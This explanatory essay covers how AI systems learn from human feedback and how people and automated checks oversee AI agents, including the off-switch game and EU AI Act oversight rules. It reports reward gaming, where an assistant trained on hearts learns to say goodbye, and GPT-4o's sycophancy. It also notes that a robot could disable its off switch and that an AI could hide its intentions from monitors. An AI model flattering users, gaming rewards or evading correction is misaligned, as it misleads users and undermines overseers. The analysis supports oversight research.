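People's descriptions of which features matter let the software create extra data. If someone says that only colour matters, the mushroom they prefer should stay preferred when the two mushrooms swap weights or smells. The software makes such swaps and applies the person's original answer to each new pair. If the two mushrooms differ in five irrelevant features, one answer yields up to 31 additional comparisons.

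Reward models trained on all three kinds of answer became accurate with fewer examples than those trained on plain comparisons, especially when few features affected the taste. The effect on people's time and frustration is less clear. People who judged each feature took significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, and they were more frustrated. Those who also wrote descriptions had the most to do, but did not differ significantly from the comparison group in time or frustration. The groups were small and consisted of different people, so this is weak evidence that writing descriptions adds no time or frustration.

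The participants also knew exactly which features counted, because the researchers had told them. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment would not have named the position of the stockings, although it seems to have influenced them most.

Swapping features also treats anything a person doesn't mention as unimportant to her. If the owner explains her choice of A by writing "the dose is right", the software infers that readability doesn't matter to her. Peng and colleagues reduce this problem by swapping only values that appear in the pair she judged, but that wouldn't help here because the two summaries differ in readability.

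The reward model also scores each feature separately and adds up the scores. This suits mushrooms better than medical summaries, where readability may be worthless or even harmful if the dose is wrong.

### Feedback in sentences

With a remark such as "slower near the table", a person can specify a feature, a direction and a place without the designer having to put any of them on a list of questions. Hirota and colleagues also use her choice of this remark over all the others she could have made. If she mentions speed and not the height of the arm, their software infers that a change in speed would probably please her more than a change in height.

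In one study, ten people used both remarks and comparisons to teach a robot arm to fetch a spoon without hitting a pan. Each person answered 20 questions in each format, and half started with comparisons. Remarks took 11.3% less time per question, even though people had to type them, because people watched only one movement instead of two. Survey scores for the remark-based system were 23.9% higher on average. People also rated the movements the robot learned from remarks higher, a statistically significant difference.

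However, eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, while only six found remarks convenient. Clicking takes less thought than writing a complaint. An interface that offers both would let the owner click, and type only when she has something to add.

Each remark in the training data described a change in one feature. Hirota and colleagues leave vaguer remarks, such as "be careful around that stove", to future work. A robot could interpret such a remark more easily if the owner pushed the robot's arm while speaking.

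### How a push and a sentence explain each other

A physical correction is ambiguous on its own. Suppose a driver takes the wheel of a partly self-driving car and steers it away from some traffic cones and through a puddle. She may want more distance from the cones, not mind puddles, or prefer that lane. If she shouts "Stay away!" without touching the wheel, the car can't tell whether she means the cones or the puddle.

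Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, in *QuickLAP*, combine the two signals. A language model receives her words along with a description of what her steering changed. It estimates which features she is talking about, how much their weights should change, and how sure it is. For each feature, the system then calculates

change in weight = (v × push + words) / (p × v + 1)

Here "push" is how much her steering changed the feature, and "words" is the change the language model inferred from her sentence. v is large when her words are vague. A larger p keeps the weight closer to its old value, and p is large for features she doesn't seem to be talking about.

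Suppose her steering takes the car one unit further from the cones and one unit closer to the puddle. The table shows how much more, or less, the car then cares about keeping its distance from each:

| Feedback | Cones | Puddle |
|---|---|---|
| Push alone | +1 | −1 |
| Push and "Stay away from the cones!" | +1.9 | −0.01 |
| Push and "Stay away!" | +0.95 | −0.85 |

For the clear sentence, the cones have v = 0.1, p = 1 and words = 2, while the puddle has v = 9, p = 100 and words = 0. For the vague sentence, both the cones and the puddle have v = 9, p = 1 and words = 0.5.

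After a push alone, the car becomes more careful about cones and less careful about puddles by the same amount. The clear sentence keeps the car from becoming less careful about puddles, because it explains which effect of the push she wanted. With the vague sentence, the push shows that she meant the cones, since she steered away from them. But the car still wrongly learns to care less about puddles, so a push only partly makes up for vague words.

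Abi Nader and colleagues report that, in simulations, combining pushes with words reduced the error in the learned weights by more than 70% compared with pushes alone. The gain was much smaller when 15 people without special training used a steering wheel and a microphone to teach a simulated car. The average error was 0.46 with the combination, 0.58 with pushes alone and 0.57 when the system updated its weights from the words alone. The reduction of about a fifth was statistically significant.

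The simulated remarks matched the system's features neatly, but real people said things like "move to the right lane", which matched none of them. One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", and the system interpreted this correctly because there was no coin on the road. People found combining remarks with pushes easier to understand than pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use. They were also teaching driving behaviour the researchers had shown them, so the study doesn't test how well people express their own preferences.

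A system can also learn from when people correct it. Bıyık objects that many robots treat every intervention as the same penalty and ignore how the person corrected them. His group models both when people intervene and when they don't. Letting the robot carry on is some evidence of approval, provided the person was watching.

### Choosing and arranging what people judge

Before anyone can give feedback, software has to select which of the AI's outputs to show. Bıyık reports that choosing comparisons by expected information gain made learning ten times as data-efficient as earlier methods. But this only helps if the AI produces useful outputs to compare. For example, if it never writes a summary that is both accurate and readable, the user can't choose one, however well the software selects the pairs.

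Shi compares six interfaces by how they select outputs, display them and collect answers. One of them, Interactive Groupwise Comparison, arranges many robot movements on a circular chart by similarity. The user picks two groups and decides which is better. If one group has five movements and the other has four, her answer labels 20 pairs. This saves a lot of time, but some of those labels will be wrong unless every movement in the group she prefers is better than every movement in the other.

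Another interface, DxHF, helps people compare long texts. A language model breaks each answer into separate claims, links similar claims across the two answers and fades those it rates as less relevant. With the medical summaries, "once a day" would be linked to "twice a day", so the owner would be much more likely to notice the conflict. She would still choose A or B, so the interface could improve her decision without passing the reason for it on to the AI.

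It also gives the language model influence over her judgement. If the model left out or faded the dose, she might miss the mistake more easily than in the original text, which she can still switch back to. Shi's comparison covers the design of the six interfaces, not how much each one improves people's judgements.

### Chat messages as training data

Developers can also learn from what people write next instead of relying on special buttons. Someone who gets an unsatisfactory answer often complains or rephrases the question. Researchers usually call this implicit feedback, even when the user means to correct the assistant.

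Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. Later in the conversations, more than half of these messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. The requests that preceded it were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found that users tended to praise the AI for going along with improper requests. An AI that learned to seek praise would therefore learn to refuse such requests less often.

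They then tested whether complaints could improve a model. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, rewrote answers that users had complained about, with or without the complaint in its input. They trained two smaller models on the rewritten answers, using conversations from two sources. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short tasks, the models trained on answers rewritten with the complaints scored higher in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex tasks, they scored lower in all four, in one case 32 instead of 52.

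One suggested explanation is that the WildBench requests were already clear. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Another language model, GPT-4, scored the answers in both tests, so the results don't show what the users would have preferred.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a way to learn from complaints without a stronger model. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user repeats that she wanted only one word. The method compares how likely the model is to produce each word of its answer with and without her complaint in its input. If the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 0.8 to 0.1, the natural logarithm of 0.1/0.8 is about −2.1, and training uses this negative number to make the word less likely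 in similar situations.

This recovers the reason behind a complaint, which a thumbs-down would lose. But it only works if the user notices what is wrong. If the owner doesn't know that summary B has the wrong dose, she may well reply "thanks, that's much clearer".

### When approval becomes the target

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's AI assistant to get more of the heart symbols that users can attach to its messages. About one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to remain active in their second week. They trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would get a heart. Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

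They then used the predicted hearts as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The assistant became more cheerful but also began to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

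The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts. But a heart is only loosely connected with how useful an answer is, and training strengthened whatever led to hearts, useful or not. The 0.95 correlation couldn't have revealed this because it came from versions not trained to earn hearts. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it might well have preferred summary B. The helpfulness score is itself a prediction from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, so the 16% drop doesn't directly measure how much worse the answers were for users.

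OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had recognised a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

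The GPT‑4o update had introduced an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The clicks probably increased the flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

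OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured flattery. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a weak check because it relied on much the same signals as the training, including thumbs-up clicks and choices between two answers. If users like flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in such a trial. The expert testers used a different kind of evidence, which is probably why they noticed something the trial missed.

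OpenAI has since promised to block releases on the basis of such impressions even when the user data look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Asking the owner later would help if her pharmacist has corrected the dose by then. If nobody has, she may still be taking twice as many tablets as she should a month later and still be satisfied with summary B.

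## What this means for human oversight of AI decisions

Someone who is satisfied with a summary that gives the wrong dose would probably also approve an action based on it. If the owner's assistant asked to order twice as many tablets, she would click "yes". Many plans for safe AI rely on a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve, or can stop or correct, an AI's actions. Under such a plan, her click is the last safeguard, but it can be as unreliable as her other signals.

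### Approval as a signal

Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory to study tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar. The theory uses two numbers to describe a reviewer's performance. Her *hit rate* is the share of harmful actions she stops, and her *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions she stops. Both depend on her *threshold*, which is how suspicious an action must look before she stops it.

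Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer, proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Alert reviewer | Tired reviewer | Perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful actions missed | 40 | 70 | 0 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 495 | 99 | 0 |
| Share of stops that are justified | 11% | 23% | 100% |
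| Share of all actions approved | 94.5% | 98.7% | 99% |

The alert reviewer misses 40 harmful actions, and only 60 of her 555 stops are justified, because harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones. When she is tired, she misses 70 harmful actions, but a manager who looked only at her stops might think she had improved, because she stops the agent less often and a larger share of her stops are justified. Her approval rate wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it is almost the same as a perfect reviewer's.

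Approval does lower the chance that an action is harmful, from 1% before review to 0.42% if the alert reviewer approves it and 0.71% if the tired reviewer does.

In this example, tiredness hardly affects her ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The usual model assumes that the suspicion each kind of action arouses follows a bell curve. Under that assumption, her hit and false-alarm rates imply that the two curves lie 1.9 standard deviations apart when she is alert and 1.8 when she is tired. Her threshold changes much more, from 1.6 to 2.3 standard deviations above the average for harmless actions. So she mainly needs a reason to be stricter, whereas a reviewer who couldn't tell the actions apart would need better information.

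How strict a reviewer should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Compared with the tired reviewer, the alert one prevents 30 more harmful actions but also stops 396 more harmless ones. The extra strictness is worthwhile if one harmful action is worse than about 13 needless stops. This is surely true of deleting a company's database, but may not be true of misnaming a file.

### How people review in practice

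*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning, or to follow a recommendation that other evidence contradicts. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore give governments false confidence in flawed algorithms. Workload is part of the problem, as Green says overseers "are on a tight schedule" (quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

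Coding agents provide recent, large-scale data. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its requests to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* earlier reported 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the actions in the example above.

Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

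This is strong evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous actions, but the 13.6% may not apply to someone working on her own project. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they had no code of their own to lose. The article also gives no false-alarm rate for them, so we can't tell whether they stopped noticing danger or raised their threshold for flagging it. And Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own automated check.

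Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users of its agent, Codex, had allowed every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, this permission covers nearly everything the requests were meant to catch.

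### Silence and consent

A system can avoid asking by treating the absence of an objection as approval. Suppose a household robot estimates a 50% chance that its owner minds what it is about to do. She is watching half the time, and when she sees something she minds, she speaks up 60% of the time. She therefore stays silent 70% of the time when she minds, and always when she doesn't. Her silence lowers the probability that she minds only to 41%. If the robot asked, and she answered correctly 90% of the time, "I don't mind" would lower it to 10%. A calm face adds little to the evidence from her silence, because it can accompany many different judgements.

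Even a perfect reading of the owner's mood wouldn't establish her consent. Consenting means allowing something through words or acts that others can recognise. The owner may be calm while the robot sorts through her letters because she thinks it is dusting the desk, but the robot still doesn't have her permission. If she has agreed to let it vacuum, it still has her permission when she frowns at the noise.

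Software can make the same mistake with words. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated check had let through and found that in most cases the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up some proposed code changes, the check took this as permission to overwrite the shared record of earlier versions. It also treated approval of one action as approval of later, similar ones.

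According to OpenAI, when a Codex user approves an action that the automated reviewer has denied, the approval allows only one retry of that exact action. Codex also reports a reviewer's failure to answer in time separately from a denial. A household robot could similarly record its owner's silence as no answer rather than as a refusal.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an AI that wants to help a person has a reason to wait for permission before acting. The robot in the model can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

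Suppose an action is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits and the owner never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which yields 6. If she makes the wrong choice at a rate e in both cases, waiting yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

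Waiting yields more than 2 only if the error rate e is below 40%. It yields 5 when e is 10% and 1 when e is 50%.

The limit of 0.4 is also the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted. When a good action helps as much as a bad one harms, a robot that calculates that its action will probably help should wait for the person's decision only if the person errs less often than the robot does. A robot that calculates a 99% chance that its owner wants her cracked bowl thrown away would therefore gain from asking only if she erred less than 1% of the time.

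The result changes when a mistake does more harm than a success does good. The alert reviewer of the coding agent stops 60 harmful actions and 495 useful ones, so her review is worthwhile if the harm from a harmful action is more than about eight times the benefit of a useful one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. They found that a robot has more reason to defer to a person when it is less certain what she wants, and less reason when her choices are less reliable. As an example of when a robot shouldn't defer, they describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

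Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an overconfident robot is hard to correct, but that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants becomes less useful. A designer therefore can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible.

All of this assumes that the robot aims to do what is good for its owner. Her decision to switch it off is then useful evidence that the action was bad. If the robot's only aim were an empty kitchen counter, her decision would provide no evidence about how to achieve that aim, and the off switch would only get in the way. So the game gives a well-intentioned AI a reason to accept correction, but it does not protect against an AI with other aims.

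Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their model the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from whether she switches it off. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself. A robot that could read its owner's messages or brain activity would have such a source.

### Authority that doesn't depend on accuracy

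On this calculation, the owner no longer gets to decide once the robot makes fewer mistakes than she does. But people usually think that someone is entitled to decide what happens to her own belongings, even if others would choose better for her. She is entitled to keep a bowl even if she later regrets it. A robot that threw it out against her wishes would wrong her, even if she later became glad it was gone.

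This argument is weaker when the decision affects someone else. A patient wants the right diagnosis, and a doctor has no personal right to get it wrong by overruling an accurate system. In such cases, the case for human authority rests on what institutions owe the people they make decisions about. Someone who is refused a benefit should be able to learn why, appeal, and hold an official responsible. An AI with a lower error rate doesn't provide any of these by itself.

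Along these lines, Green proposes that before government agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify its use, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain democratic approval. People would then decide whether and how to use a system, without having to spot every harmful action. Similarly, the owner could let the robot sort her rubbish but keep the right to change the rules or take the task back.

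The argument doesn't justify having someone click "approve" on decisions she can't assess. Green warns that such arrangements help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for their algorithms. The reviewer who missed 70 harmful actions would get the blame, although whoever gave her 10,000 actions to check had more control over the result.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) includes education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the high-risk uses. An ordinary coding assistant would usually not count as high-risk.

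According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must enable the people assigned to this task, as far as is appropriate, to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
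- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each missed 40% of the false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 16%. But two people looking at the same blurred image may well make the same mistake. The law also allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

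These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them shortly before the original deadline of 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, has been in force since 27 July. On the European Commission's current timeline, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

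Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but someone can know about the bias and still approve a dangerous command. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button and a trained reviewer, but an alert reviewer and a tired one would both pass. An experiment could plant harmful actions and count how many each reviewer stops. If the alert reviewer is expected to stop 60% and the tired one 30%, then with 20 planted actions each, the expected gap would be twice its standard error, so even a small experiment would be more informative than a checklist.

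The Act also limits the use of facial expressions and tone of voice as feedback. It bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5*). The law firm Freshfields explains that the ban is mainly meant to prevent discrimination and intrusion where one side has much more power. For example, an employee may not feel free to refuse if her manager wants to point a camera at her face.

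The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement.

A company in the EU therefore generally can't train a warehouse robot on its workers' frowns. The ban doesn't cover private homes as such, though a home might count as a workplace for a cleaner employed there. The ban applies less clearly to error-related potentials, since a decoder that detects only that someone noticed a mistake may not be inferring an emotion.

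### How to help reviewers

The data on coding agents support asking people fewer questions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex. It could carry out 9,280 of them inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where a program can do little damage. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. When a second AI reviewed them instead, it rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those, so only three questions reached the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users whose agent asks for too many routine approvals to adjust the sandbox's limits first, and not to make the reviewer more lenient.

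Asking users better questions may matter as much as asking fewer. Reducing fatigue can't be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. A plan describes what the agent is trying to do, which a user can judge more easily than a line of code. But users may also reject plans over taste, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more dangers.

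Fewer questions also leave more time for each one. At 30 seconds each, 720 decisions take six hours, while three decisions at two minutes each take six minutes. There is less evidence that more time improves decisions. Green considers *cognitive forcing* promising. It makes people think before they accept a system's advice, for instance by having them write down their own answer first. This could help a reviewer who would otherwise click out of habit, but it can't make up for information missing from the screen.

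Explanations seem to help more when they go from the reviewer to the AI than the other way around. In OpenAI's internal use, the reviewing AI explains each rejection, and Codex then finds an acceptable way to continue in more than half of cases. Green, however, finds that explaining an algorithm's output to people does little to improve their oversight. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from its automated check so that they can't sway the check toward approval. When the company included those messages and the results of earlier commands, the check performed worse on its test of actions that went beyond what users wanted. These experiments tested software, but a persuasive explanation could mislead a human reviewer too.

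Making actions reversible reduces the need for good judgement beforehand. In the off-switch example, suppose the owner can undo a bad action, so that she loses 1 instead of 10. Acting at once then yields 5.6 on average, while waiting for an owner who errs 10% of the time yields about 5.4. Acting at once is therefore slightly better, provided that she notices mistakes in time. To give her that time, the robot could keep bowls in a box for a month before throwing them out. Claude Code uses the same principle when it edits files inside a project without asking, because users can review the changes afterwards. None of these companies has published an experiment that isolates the effect of reversibility, so the case for it rests mainly on this kind of reasoning.

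AI checks have the strongest measured results. On 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic employees were using, the automated check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it missed 17%. If both rates held for the coding agent with 100 harmful actions, the check would stop 83 of them and only about 40 harmless ones, while the alert reviewer would stop 60 harmful actions and 495 harmless ones. But 52 cases is a small sample, and the two rates come from different sets of actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of comparable but artificial actions. It approved about 99% of real requests.

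Results from everyday use are harder to interpret. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

An AI that assists a human reviewer also needs a sensible threshold for flagging problems. OpenAI trained a model to help its engineers review code and let it miss a few more problems in return for fewer false alarms, because people ignore tools that bother them too often.

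Adding a person after the automated check may help little. In Anthropic's experiment, the check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had stopped only six of those. If their mistakes had been independent of the software's, they would have stopped about 16. Commands the software misses may also be harder for people to recognise.

Both companies also warn against relying on these checks alone. Trębacz and colleagues say their check doesn't protect against an AI that hides its intentions, because the AI's requests may look harmless. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
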